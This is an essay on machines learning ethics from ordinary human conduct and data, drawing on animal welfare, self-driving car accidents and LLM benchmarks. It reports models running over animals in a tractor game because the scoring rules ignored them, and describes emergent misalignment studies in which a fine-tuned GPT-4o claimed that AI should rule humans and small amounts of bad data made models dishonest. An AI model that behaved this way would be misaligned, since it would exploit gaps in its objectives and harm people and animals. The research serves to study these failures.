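This is a fair answer to the charge that they endorsed factory farming. It doesn't solve the problem for a designer, because their formula can't distinguish a universal moral guideline from a widespread habit. If nearly every recorded shopper who is asked to get a burger chooses beef, a robot that chooses a bean burger could incur the penalty meant for cutting in line. Someone has to remove food choices from the records first, and deciding which choices to remove requires a moral assumption.

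Their own example of a universal guideline is that drivers avoid hitting animals. In an experiment published in 2007, Paul Ashley and colleagues put decoy snakes and turtles on a road in Ontario, along with other objects for comparison, and watched how drivers reacted. They estimated that about 2.7 per cent of drivers hit the reptile decoys on purpose.

This supports Wu and Lin on deliberate cruelty. More than 97 per cent of drivers did not aim at the animals, and a car that learned from them would not aim at animals either. But the result comes from one road, and people may treat a kitten differently from a snake. A small minority can also do a lot of damage. If each driver independently had a 2.7 per cent chance of aiming at a turtle, and the turtle stayed on the road while 25 cars passed, there would be about an even chance that at least one driver aimed at it.

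Not aiming at an animal is also a low standard. Singer and Tse point out that drivers could hit fewer animals by slowing down or by not driving at dusk and at night, when animals are more likely to be on the road, but that people rarely consider doing so. Drivers commonly avoid an animal when that is easy and otherwise keep driving at their usual speed. A car trained on ordinary driving would learn to do the same, including neglecting these precautions.

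### Harms that nobody reports

Singer and Tse extend their criticism to any machine that learns from human approval. If people reward what they currently approve of, and most people give animals little weight, the machine will learn to do the same without anyone programming it to. They tested Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgements, and found that it had learned such attitudes. Who rates the machine's behaviour is therefore critical.

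Developers often try to correct biased data by making it represent the population better. Hagendorff and colleagues explain why this doesn't help much with bias against animals. Data that gives pigs less weight than dogs may represent the population accurately, because a large majority of people treat pigs as less important. They therefore distinguish between modelling the world as it is and modelling it as it should be. Modelling it as it should be requires a moral assumption about animals that the developer can't get from the data.

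People can also rate only the harms they notice. Singer and Tse reviewed 68 published statements on AI ethics and found only two that arguably cover animals, because they refer to "sentient beings". They ask readers to imagine a household robot that painfully bumps into a baby while the parents are out of the room. Everyone would agree that the collision matters even if no one reports it. A collision with the family dog may also leave no evidence, and the dog can't tell its owner about it. If raters never learn of such accidents, they will rate the robot as highly as a careful one.

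People who complain about a machine or switch it off give its developers useful information. Animals can't correct a machine in these ways, and they usually don't know that it can be switched off. Singer and Tse suggest that developers work with experts in animal behaviour to interpret animals' sounds, expressions and movements, along with measurements such as heart rate and hormone levels. They want independent experts to make the final assessments, because a factory farm's owner has a financial interest in the result. They also want machines to detect and record the harm they cause, and developers to report it to regulators and animal protection groups.

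Animals' behavior could fill some of the gap in the evidence, because animals reveal some preferences by what they approach and avoid. Inverse reinforcement learning could therefore work for a hen in principle, but the designer would still have to weigh her preferences against those of the person buying her eggs.

### Self-driving cars

Singer and Tse cite estimates that vehicles kill between 89 and 340 million birds a year in the United States, and about 39,600 medium-sized and large mammals a year in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. They argue that hitting animals was always an ethical problem, which people ignored, and that self-driving cars with better cameras and faster reactions could make many of these deaths avoidable. Once a company can prevent them without much burden on people, it has less excuse for not doing so.

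They worry that companies and regulators will instead accept cars that treat animals as human drivers do. They argue that self-driving is probably the last form of driving, so a standard adopted early could last for a very long time. Companies already use human drivers as a benchmark for accidents involving people. After a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison is reasonable as evidence that the car did better than a person, but human driving would be a poor target for the treatment of animals if drivers have never tried very hard to avoid them.

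Two accidents in San Francisco in late 2025 show how hard the comparison can be. In one, a Waymo taxi pulling away from the kerb killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop. Waymo said the cat had run under the car as it started to move, according to *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק* in Globes. But the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) that video showed the cat under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to lure him out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. People also asked why the cars had no sensors to detect animals underneath them, SFist reported in *Randa's Market, Home of the Late KitKat* (2026).

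Weeks later, another Waymo hit an unleashed dog. Its owners had it put down because they could not afford the treatment, which would have cost the equivalent of more than 300,000 Swedish kronor, according to *Koppla husdjuren*, an article by the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. Waymo said in its defence that the animals had appeared suddenly and from difficult angles.

Two accidents can't show whether Waymo's cars hit animals more or less often than human drivers do. That comparison would require collisions per mile for both, including collisions with animals that have no owner to report them. But KitKat's case suggests a weakness in learning from ordinary driving, because the best warning was a woman crouching beside a parked car, and recordings of traffic probably contain very few examples of how drivers respond to that.

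Mourners built a street altar to KitKat, and a county supervisor proposed a non-binding resolution in favour of letting counties, instead of the state, regulate self-driving cars, according to *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column. The resolution failed. Waymo apologised but denied fault, and promised a donation to an animal shelter in the cat's name.

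Concern for pets may already influence how companies operate. On 3 October 2026, Tesla extended the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem at night was to avoid running over hard-to-see pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac", as Potter reported in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. If that is why the service stops at 11 p.m., Tesla is giving up night-time fares partly to protect animals. Tesla may also have other reasons, since its cars rely on cameras and American regulators are investigating how well its driving software detects hazards in poor visibility.

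Musk's remark was about pets, and KitKat was known by name in his neighbourhood. Birds and frogs have no comparable group of customers concerned about them. This fits Singer and Tse's concession that a car that refused to enter any area full of small animals might be the only truly ethical one in some places, but that hardly anyone would buy it and less scrupulous companies would take its customers. They conclude that a commercial product's ethical standards can't be too far above those of its buyers, and that companies should start with animals that are easy to identify.

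The concession limits how fast a company can improve its products, but it doesn't make the buyers' views correct. Singer and Tse themselves think a car should refuse to drive over large numbers of migrating crabs even where the law allows it. They also praise the authorities on Christmas Island for closing some roads when many crabs are crossing. A road closure applies to every car, so no company loses customers by sparing the crabs.

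## What language models learn from ordinary human data

Singer and Tse expected machines that learn from human approval to pick up common attitudes to animals. Language models are a good test of this. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of text that people wrote for other purposes. They then train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This second stage is their main chance to change what the model learned from the text. The model's moral judgments may therefore reflect what most people think, what its developer wanted, or both.

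### Delphi's verdicts on animals

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an early language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Users described an everyday act and Delphi returned a short moral verdict. A system like this depends on most people making sound moral judgements, rather than on most people acting ethically.

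Singer and Tse asked Delphi about killing and eating various animals.

| Act | Rated wrong | Rated okay |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Dog, cat, fish | Chicken, pig, cow, shrimp |
| Eating | Dog, cat | Chicken, fish, shrimps, crabs, eggs |

Delphi's verdicts closely follow the eating habits of English-speaking countries. The human judgements it learned from already implied that pigs matter less than dogs, so nobody had to write that rule. The only surprising verdicts were on fish, which Delphi rated as wrong to kill but okay to eat.

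This was a small test, and the phrases gave no context. Someone who reads "killing a pig" may picture a slaughterhouse, while "killing a dog" suggests an act of cruelty, so the imagined circumstances could explain part of the difference. That explanation works less well for the verdicts on eating.

Delphi's developers warned against using it for advice. They had also made it less racist and sexist than earlier versions, though Singer and Tse saw no similar effort on behalf of animals. Correcting the racism and sexism was sensible, but it means the developers judged those subjects by a moral standard of their own rather than by popular opinion, while leaving the popular view of pigs in place.

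### Speciesism recognised but rarely condemned

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test of 17 models from six developers. The benchmark contains 1,003 short first-person statements, such as a remark that a new pigskin jacket is soft and durable. More than half concern meat, and the rest cover hunting, fur, leather and other uses of animals. Each model had to classify every statement as speciesist or not, and separately as morally wrong or acceptable.

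On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong, though both figures varied widely between models.

| Model | Called speciesist | Called morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83% | 21% |
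| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 19% |
| o3-mini | 47% | 23% |

Newer and more capable models were not consistently better at recognising speciesism or more likely to condemn it. For instance, condemnation fell with each of the three Gemini versions.

The models condemned 49 per cent of the statements about fur, 38 per cent of those about hunting, 30 per cent of those about leather and 28 per cent of those about meat. This order matches Western attitudes, which have turned against fur but not against meat. The models also condemned 69 per cent of the statements about rabbits and only 27 per cent of those about sheep. Some of that gap may come from how people in the statements used each animal, because the results for each species are not broken down by use.

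#### How the models compared with people

Seven models also took three psychological tests that researchers had already given to Americans. On one of these, Caviola, Everett and Faber's speciesism questionnaire, the models scored as less speciesist than the public. On its scale of 1 to 7, people averaged 3.6, while the models ranged from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The sinking-boat dilemmas, in which one boat carries people and the other carries dogs or pigs, gave the opposite result. On a scale where 0 means no preference and about 15 means always saving the humans, adults averaged 9.9 when the animals were dogs and 12.3 when they were pigs. Every model scored above 13 in both cases, and most would always save one human over 100 dogs. Between a dog and a pig, people favoured the dog, but the models were mostly indifferent.

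In the last test, a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same disease, and there was medicine for only one. Each had either high or low mental abilities, depending on the version. People favoured the human in every version. When the two had equal abilities, every model rated saving the human and saving the chimpanzee as equally right. When the chimpanzee had the higher abilities, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee.

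Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to mental ability, not to species as such, and put humans first in the boats because they assume humans have more of it. That would explain all three results. But the descriptions in the disease test drew attention to mental ability, and the models might have responded just as strongly to an irrelevant trait if the descriptions had stressed one. The models also differed from people when choosing between two humans. Nearly all the models strongly preferred the more intelligent one, while people showed only a weak preference.

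#### What the models wrote

The researchers also asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with the phrase 59 per cent of the time on average, although Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95 per cent of the time. They justified the violence in 19 per cent of the texts about farmed animals and under 1 per cent of those about the other animals.

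The same kind of model that was indifferent between a drowning dog and a drowning pig would help with a text about slaughtering the pig but refuse one about slaughtering the dog. This is the clearest sign in the study that models reproduce the ordinary distinction between food and pets. Models can evidently express very different attitudes when asked directly about a principle than when given a routine request for text, just as people's survey answers differ from what they buy.

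#### What the scores can't show

The 86 per cent figure is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because every statement in the benchmark is speciesist. A model that called every sentence about animals speciesist would have scored 100 per cent. The benchmark would also need harmless statements to show whether a model can tell them from speciesist ones.

Nobody gave the 1,003 statements to a sample of people, so the 34 per cent figure can't show whether models condemn these practices more or less often than the public does. Whether the figure is too low also depends on a moral assumption. Someone who sees nothing wrong with leather boots will think a model that accepts them is correct, not biased. The factual finding that models condemn fur much more often than meat doesn't depend on that assumption.

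Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements and was one of the models tested, although three people reviewed its work. The psychological tests were probably in the models' training data, so the models might have learned which answers looked good. Developers have since released newer models.

### Tests of reasoning and of action

Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* scores how well a model reasons about animals, not which conclusion it reaches. Another model grades the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as acknowledging evidence that an animal can suffer and suggesting ways to reduce harm. The first version of the benchmark built the legal status quo into its scoring by penalising answers that might help with illegal acts, including animal rescue, while treating legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. On the new version, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored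 0.65.

These numbers are hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA*, which uses the benchmark's later name, tested the model Qwen3-32B by telling it to answer first as an opponent of speciesism and then as a follower of Descartes who regards animals as machines. The benchmark ranked the two roles correctly, but the scores ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84. Without either instruction, Qwen3-32B congratulated a user on a pigskin jacket without mentioning the pig, yet it scored 0.79, near the top of that range.

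Readers can also dispute the criteria. One answer lost marks for saving a wild boar before a farmed pig on the grounds that wild boars matter more to their ecosystem. A reader objected that it was hard to see the prejudice in this.

#### Booking a bullfight

Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when they can act. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, they had ten models book trips for users who never mentioned animals. One user wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The seven options included a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, as well as a flamenco show and a visit to the cathedral roof.

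Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so only 19 per cent of the time. But the researchers wrote the harmful option to be the best match for each request, so a model that tried to please the user would also score below chance. The researchers plan to find out what human travel agents would book, and until then the results can't show whether the models are worse than people.

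When the instructions were changed so that the models worked for a fictional company that favoured experiences good for people, animals and places, the share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models had evidently learned enough about animal welfare to apply it, but most didn't do so without such instructions.

#### Driving over the pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as drivers of simulated harvesting tractors. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually took two units of fuel. The tractors had plenty of fuel. All the models avoided rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls.

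One version of the instructions told the models that they would also be scored on morality, but did not define morality or mention how to treat animals. The other version mentioned only the harvest and teamwork. The table shows how often eight of the models chose to drive over an animal. The researchers excluded Claude Sonnet 5 from this comparison because its reasoning mode did not work properly in one version.

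| Model | With the moral instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The right-hand column doesn't seem to copy human conduct, since few farmers would run over the family's pig to save a little fuel. The models seem instead to have treated the scoring rules as covering everything that mattered, much as the supermarket robot drives past the puddle because its reward doesn't account for puddles. In one case, DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned that the instructions mentioned no penalty for hitting the pig.

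When given the moral instruction, all nine models hit wild animals more often than farmed ones, and every model hit boars more often than pigs. This reverses the pattern in the text-continuation test, where farmed animals fared worse. But the non-farmed animals in that test were mostly pets, whereas a wild boar on a farm belongs to nobody. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they were property.

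The moral instruction was also fragile. With its reasoning mode switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove the tractor over 94 per cent of the animals despite the instruction. Adding four points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals driven over from about 3 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4 to 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect.

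This was a game, and models may behave differently when they control real machines. But the rates don't seem to be low because the models guessed the purpose of the test. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that they were being scored on how they treated animals, both drove over fewer than 1 per cent of them, well below their usual rates.

### Whether a mostly good dataset is enough

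Defenders of the majority premise who accept that models learn some bad attitudes cannot rely on good examples to outweigh the bad ones. The good examples did not do so in the imaginary town, where the bad ones were concentrated in one kind of situation. Experiments on language models have also found that bad examples on one subject affect a model's behaviour on others.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

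The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. Training on the same kind of code did not make the model hostile when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. From the original examples, the model had apparently learned something like "I am an assistant that harms users", as well as how to write insecure code.

All the examples in that experiment were bad. Later experiments mixed good and bad ones:

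- Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect answers on subjects such as health and car maintenance. Broad misalignment appeared when somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent of the answers were incorrect, depending on the subject.
- XuHao Hu and colleagues found a much lower threshold for dishonesty. When 1 per cent of the examples in an otherwise ordinary training set were bad, honest behaviour fell by more than 20 per cent. In a simulation where a model learned from its users, it became more dishonest when only 10 per cent of them were biased.

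No single share of good examples makes a dataset safe. In OpenAI's experiments, a dataset with a clear majority of good answers could still produce a broadly misaligned model in some subjects, and Hu's results suggest that even a large majority may not protect honesty. These experiments used small datasets at the end of training, where each example has much more influence than a sentence among trillions of words of ordinary text. The percentages therefore can't be used directly to estimate how much bad conduct a general collection of human writing can safely contain.

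The damage can be partly reversed. Wang and colleagues largely restored their models with a few hundred good examples. But *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites other research in which such repairs worked in conversation and failed in other settings.

Training a model on text that reflects wrongs nearly everyone commits may be less likely to cause emergent misalignment than training it on insecure code. A recipe for roast chicken is little evidence that its writer is malicious, because kind people write such recipes too. A model can therefore learn the attitude to chickens that the recipe reflects without behaving any worse towards people. If so, a developer who checks the model for hostility, lies or dangerous advice would find nothing wrong.

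### Training data or later training

The travel experiment provides some evidence that the original text matters. Brazilek and colleagues used web searches, news articles and Wikipedia to measure how much of the public discussion of each activity concerned its effects on animals. Models avoided an activity more often when its harm to animals took up a larger share of the discussion. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent.

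The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. This figure is based on only 13 activities, and the researchers could not inspect the training data. The total amount of criticism predicted less well than its share, as one would expect if the models had learned what people usually say about an activity. If so, a well-founded objection that few people mention would have little influence.

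Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote a program to generate thousands of documents in which considering animals' welfare was a normal part of good decision-making, and trained a small version of Llama on them. That model scored 77 per cent on the animal benchmark, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison was biased towards the documents, which supplied about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

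That last result suggests that later training can unintentionally erode an attitude. A developer who adds examples to make a model better at following instructions might also weaken its concern for animals. The wording of the added text may matter too. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) examines how a passage's language shifts a model's reasoning about animal welfare, such as whether it states plainly that an animal is trapped or reports that sensors suggest one may be.

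The results for two models in the speciesism study also suggest that later training affects how often a model condemns speciesist statements. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model but trained them differently afterwards. R1 condemned 40 per cent of the statements and V3 condemned 33 per cent, although R1 recognised fewer of them as speciesist. The text used to train the base model can't explain that gap, because both models had learned from it.

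These results are therefore easier to explain by human writing and later training together than by either alone. Human writing is the obvious source of judgments that follow custom, such as accepting meat more readily than fur. Later training is a likely cause of judgments that depart from custom, such as treating dogs and pigs alike in a sinking boat or refusing to favour a human over an equally able chimpanzee, but familiarity with the tests could also be responsible. To settle the question, researchers would need to give the same animal tests to a major commercial model before and after each stage of its training.

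Instructions at the time of use can matter as much as either. The fictional travel company's statement of its values changed some models' bookings by more than 70 percentage points. Removing the moral instruction from the tractor game changed GPT-5.6 Terra from the most careful driver into one that ran over every animal it met. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may therefore determine how the product treats animals by what it includes in the instructions or doesn't think to mention.

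## Whether common conduct can show what is right

Language models that object to fur more often than to meat are following custom. Whether that is a fault depends on the bridge claim, that what most people do is a sign of what is right. A designer could take this claim to mean that "right" is defined as what most people do, that records of conduct prove what is right, or, more modestly, that common conduct is evidence, which makes it more likely that an act is right but can mislead. The classic philosophical objections refute the first two versions but are much weaker against the third.

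### "Is" and "ought"

Around 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from discussing what is the case to discussing what ought to be the case without justifying the change. Philosophers often use "Hume's Law" to mean that no statement about what is the case entails a statement about what ought to be the case, although Hume's meaning is controversial, as Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*.

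In the imaginary town, eight in ten people walk past someone who has collapsed. This fact alone doesn't imply anything about what a robot should do. If the designer adds the premise that whatever most people do is right, it follows that the robot should walk past too. The argument is valid, but the added premise is false. Wu and Lin openly state a premise of this kind, so they don't derive an "ought" from an "is", but they still need to give a reason to believe the premise.

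Hume also considered whether ingratitude is wrong because people are generally grateful. He doubted that they are, and asked whether an exception to a general rule is a crime merely because it is an exception. Ethics shaping treats exceptions as wrong for that reason, since it penalises acts for being rare.

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore called the mistake of defining goodness as a natural property, such as being pleasant, the "naturalistic fallacy". If "good" meant "what most people do", it would be pointless to ask whether what most people do is good. People can sensibly ask this, so the two expressions don't mean the same thing. Some philosophers reply that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. But a designer who equated right conduct with common conduct would have to say that most people in a town of thieves act ethically.

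Immanuel Kant argued that nobody can derive morality from examples, because one must first use moral principles to judge whether an example is worth following. He applied this even to Jesus. He also held that people have a duty to be sincere friends even if there has never been a sincere friend.

Kant was willing to grant that most human actions are correct, which is roughly the act reading of the majority premise. His complaint was that people often do the right thing because it suits them. Motives matter even to a robot's designer who cares only about behavior, because they affect what people do when circumstances change. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers treats regulars as an honest one would, but he may cheat a tourist who will never return. If he would, records of how he treats his regular customers will mislead a robot that serves tourists.

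### Mimetic and anchored alignment

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) applied these objections to value alignment, the attempt to make machines act on human values. Mimetic alignment copies the values people display in their behaviour, survey answers or language. Anchored alignment bases a machine's behaviour on ethical principles or on things valuable for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health.

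They illustrate the difference with honesty. An anchored machine would always be honest, apart from recognised exceptions such as lying to an armed madman who asks where your spouse is, while a mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person. If it matched the average in the coin-flip experiments, it would claim to have won after about three in ten lost tosses.

A designer could try to justify copying people with the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but object to the premise on two grounds. First, people cheat a little, and machines that did the same would cause harm. Second, the premise is self-defeating, because people see others behave badly and don't want to share the values they observe. The second objection is strong against copying what people do but weaker against copying what they think, because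 someone who complains about other people's cheating reveals a value that a machine could usefully learn.

Two cases from Kim and colleagues show how much a machine's behavior depends on the people it learns from. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, began to write racist and misogynistic messages after users sent it similar ones. A robot wheelchair that Johnson and Kuipers developed learned from pedestrians to keep to the right, which was helpful. Kim and colleagues suggest that it would have become a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street where people jostle each other.

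They classify the wheelchair as a hybrid because its designers anchored it by choosing a setting where people behaved well. The boundary between the two kinds of alignment is therefore less sharp than it first appears. Wu and Lin's restriction to "normal circumstances" could also be an anchor if they defined it.

### Past majorities

Anyone who treats common conduct as a sign of what is right has to explain the many societies in which most people accepted slavery or the persecution of minorities. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably committing a comparable wrong without knowing it. He counts a wrong as a moral catastrophe if it is serious, happens on a large scale, and involves many members of society, including those who only buy the resulting products or fail to object.

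Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every society in history has had terrible moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams sees no reason to think that the present generation is the first to get everything right, especially since its parents' generation did not. He admits that he is not a historian and that his view of past wrongdoers' sincerity is largely an impression.

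This argument doesn't depend on today's majority being right that slavery is wrong. If a Roman majority accepted slavery and a modern majority condemns it, at least one of them is wrong. The argument assumes that there is a truth about slavery that doesn't depend on what a society thinks. Williams states this assumption and notes that a moral relativist would reject it.

His second argument concerns how small doubts add up. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices, such as the high rate of imprisonment in the United States, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is

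$$0.95^{15}\approx 0.46$$

so it is more likely than not that at least one practice is catastrophic. The figure would be higher than 46 per cent if the same underlying mistake could affect many of the judgements at once. Williams thinks that it is already generous, because a full list would be longer and some of the risks would exceed 5 per cent. Some possible mistakes also exclude each other. For instance, a society may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, so avoiding one mistake can mean committing the other.

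A machine that copies common conduct copies hundreds of practices, so it could easily pick up a serious vice even if each practice is very likely to be acceptable. But Roman history still leaves room for treating common conduct as evidence of what is right. Romans presumably fed their children and kept most of their promises to each other, and a machine could have learned something useful from that. Their worst wrongs were in how they treated people who had little power over them.

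### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal what people are trying to achieve, however much of it a machine observes. A designer therefore can't avoid copying people's mistakes just by using inverse reinforcement learning to infer their goals from behaviour alone.

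What people do depends both on what they want and on how they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the first with a reward $R$ and the second with a "planner" $p$, which turns a reward into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The machine can observe only $\pi$. For any planner $p$, one can define a perverse planner $-p$, which treats every reward as though it were its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. If someone with the opposite reward uses the perverse planner, the two minus signs cancel:

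$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

Suppose a woman always stops when she comes across someone who has collapsed, though she could walk on. At least three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Account | Value to her of stopping | Value to her of walking on | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and rational | +1 | −1 | Takes the act with the higher value |
| Cruel and perverse | −1 | +1 | Takes the act with the lower value |
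| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Stops whatever the values are |

If the first account were true, a robot meant to help her would make it easier for her to stop; if the second were true, it would lead her away from the person on the ground. More footage of her stopping wouldn't show which account is true, because both predict that she stops. Including occasional lapses wouldn't help either, since a perverse person can lapse as often as a rational one.

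The second account sounds absurd, and scientists would normally reject it in favor of a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes only a short instruction, so the perverse account is almost as simple as the kind one. The indifferent account can be simpler still, because it describes what she does without separating her goals from her mistakes.

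Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person would be especially complicated. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants would have to correct for many such effects. They present this part of their case as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a realistic account.

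Their poker example shows how opposite goals can produce the same act without anyone being perverse. Alice has a strong hand and must either call, which means staying in to compare hands, or fold, which means giving up. She calls. She may want to win money and think that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confident manner that his hand is stronger. If she thinks in either case that calling has a 90 per cent chance of producing the result she wants, and she values the two results at plus and minus $100, calling is worth

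$$0.9\times 100-0.1\times 100=80$$

to her, whichever result she wants.

An observer could learn more by watching Alice when she knows what cards Bob holds, but would have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could also read her code to see whether it estimates the strength of the cards or analyses Bob's behaviour. That works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a human brain has no such labels to read.

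Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. They call these assumptions "normative" and hope a machine will need only a few of them.

They describe their result as an instance of the problem Hume raised, but the two are not quite the same. What Alice wants is a fact about her, even if it is hidden. A machine that could infer this with certainty would still need a moral assumption to determine whether to help her get what she wants.

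The formula in ethics shaping has a similar symmetry when there are two options, although ethics shaping doesn't infer goals. Suppose 95 out of 100 people walk round a spill and five report it. If walking round it is right and each person has a 95 per cent chance of acting rightly, the probability of this exact split is about 18 per cent. The probability is the same if reporting it is right and each person has only a 5 per cent chance of acting rightly. Changing Wu and Lin's setting from 0.95 to 0.05 would therefore reverse every verdict, and the formula would fit the records equally well. A designer needs a reason other than the records to think that people are more often right than wrong.

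### Condorcet's jury theorem

If there is such a reason, agreement among many people can be remarkably good evidence. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed this in 1785. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each person has the same probability $p$ of choosing correctly, and that their choices are independent. For an odd number of people $n$, the probability that the majority is correct is

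$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three people and $p=0.6$, the probability that all three are correct is 0.216 and the probability that exactly two are correct is 0.432, so the majority has a 64.8 per cent chance of being correct. With 101 people, the chance is about 98 per cent. If $p$ is greater than one half, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the group grows.

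The closer each member is to guessing, the larger the group must be for its majority to be reliable. If each member has a probability of $p=0.6$ of being right, the majority is right more than 80 per cent of the time once the group has 17 members, according to *Long descriptions for some figures in Jury Theorems*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With $p=0.51$, the group needs 1,771 members to reach the same level.

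The theorem gives a designer some reason not to exclude ordinary people in favour of a select few. If 11 carefully chosen people are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, less often than the majority of 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Hagendorff's proposal to filter the data would lose some of this advantage of learning from the public.

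But the theorem works just as strongly in reverse when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 people has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 2 per cent of the time, so the designer would do much better to ask one of them at random.

#### How shared influences break independence

Independence is a demanding assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people can fail to be independent even if they never speak to each other, because the same evidence, language and ideas can influence them all. If a witness lies convincingly, the whole jury may make the same mistake.

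For example, suppose people face clear situations three-quarters of the time and misleading ones the rest of the time. In a clear situation each person has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and in a misleading one only 30 per cent. Each person is then right 60 per cent of the time overall:

$$0.75\times 0.7+0.25\times 0.3=0.6$$

If 101 such people were independent, their majority would be right 98 per cent of the time. But it will be right in almost every clear situation and wrong in almost every misleading one, or right about 75 per cent of the time overall. Adding a million more people won't improve on this. Nor can we tell from the size of the majority which kind of situation it is, since about 71 people in 101 agree in both.

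To guarantee that the majority is nearly always right, the designer would have to assume that people are better than chance in each kind of situation. This assumption is close to the situation reading of the majority premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between it and independence. If situations are divided finely enough to account for all the shared influences, independence becomes more plausible, but there will almost inevitably be some situations in which most people go wrong.

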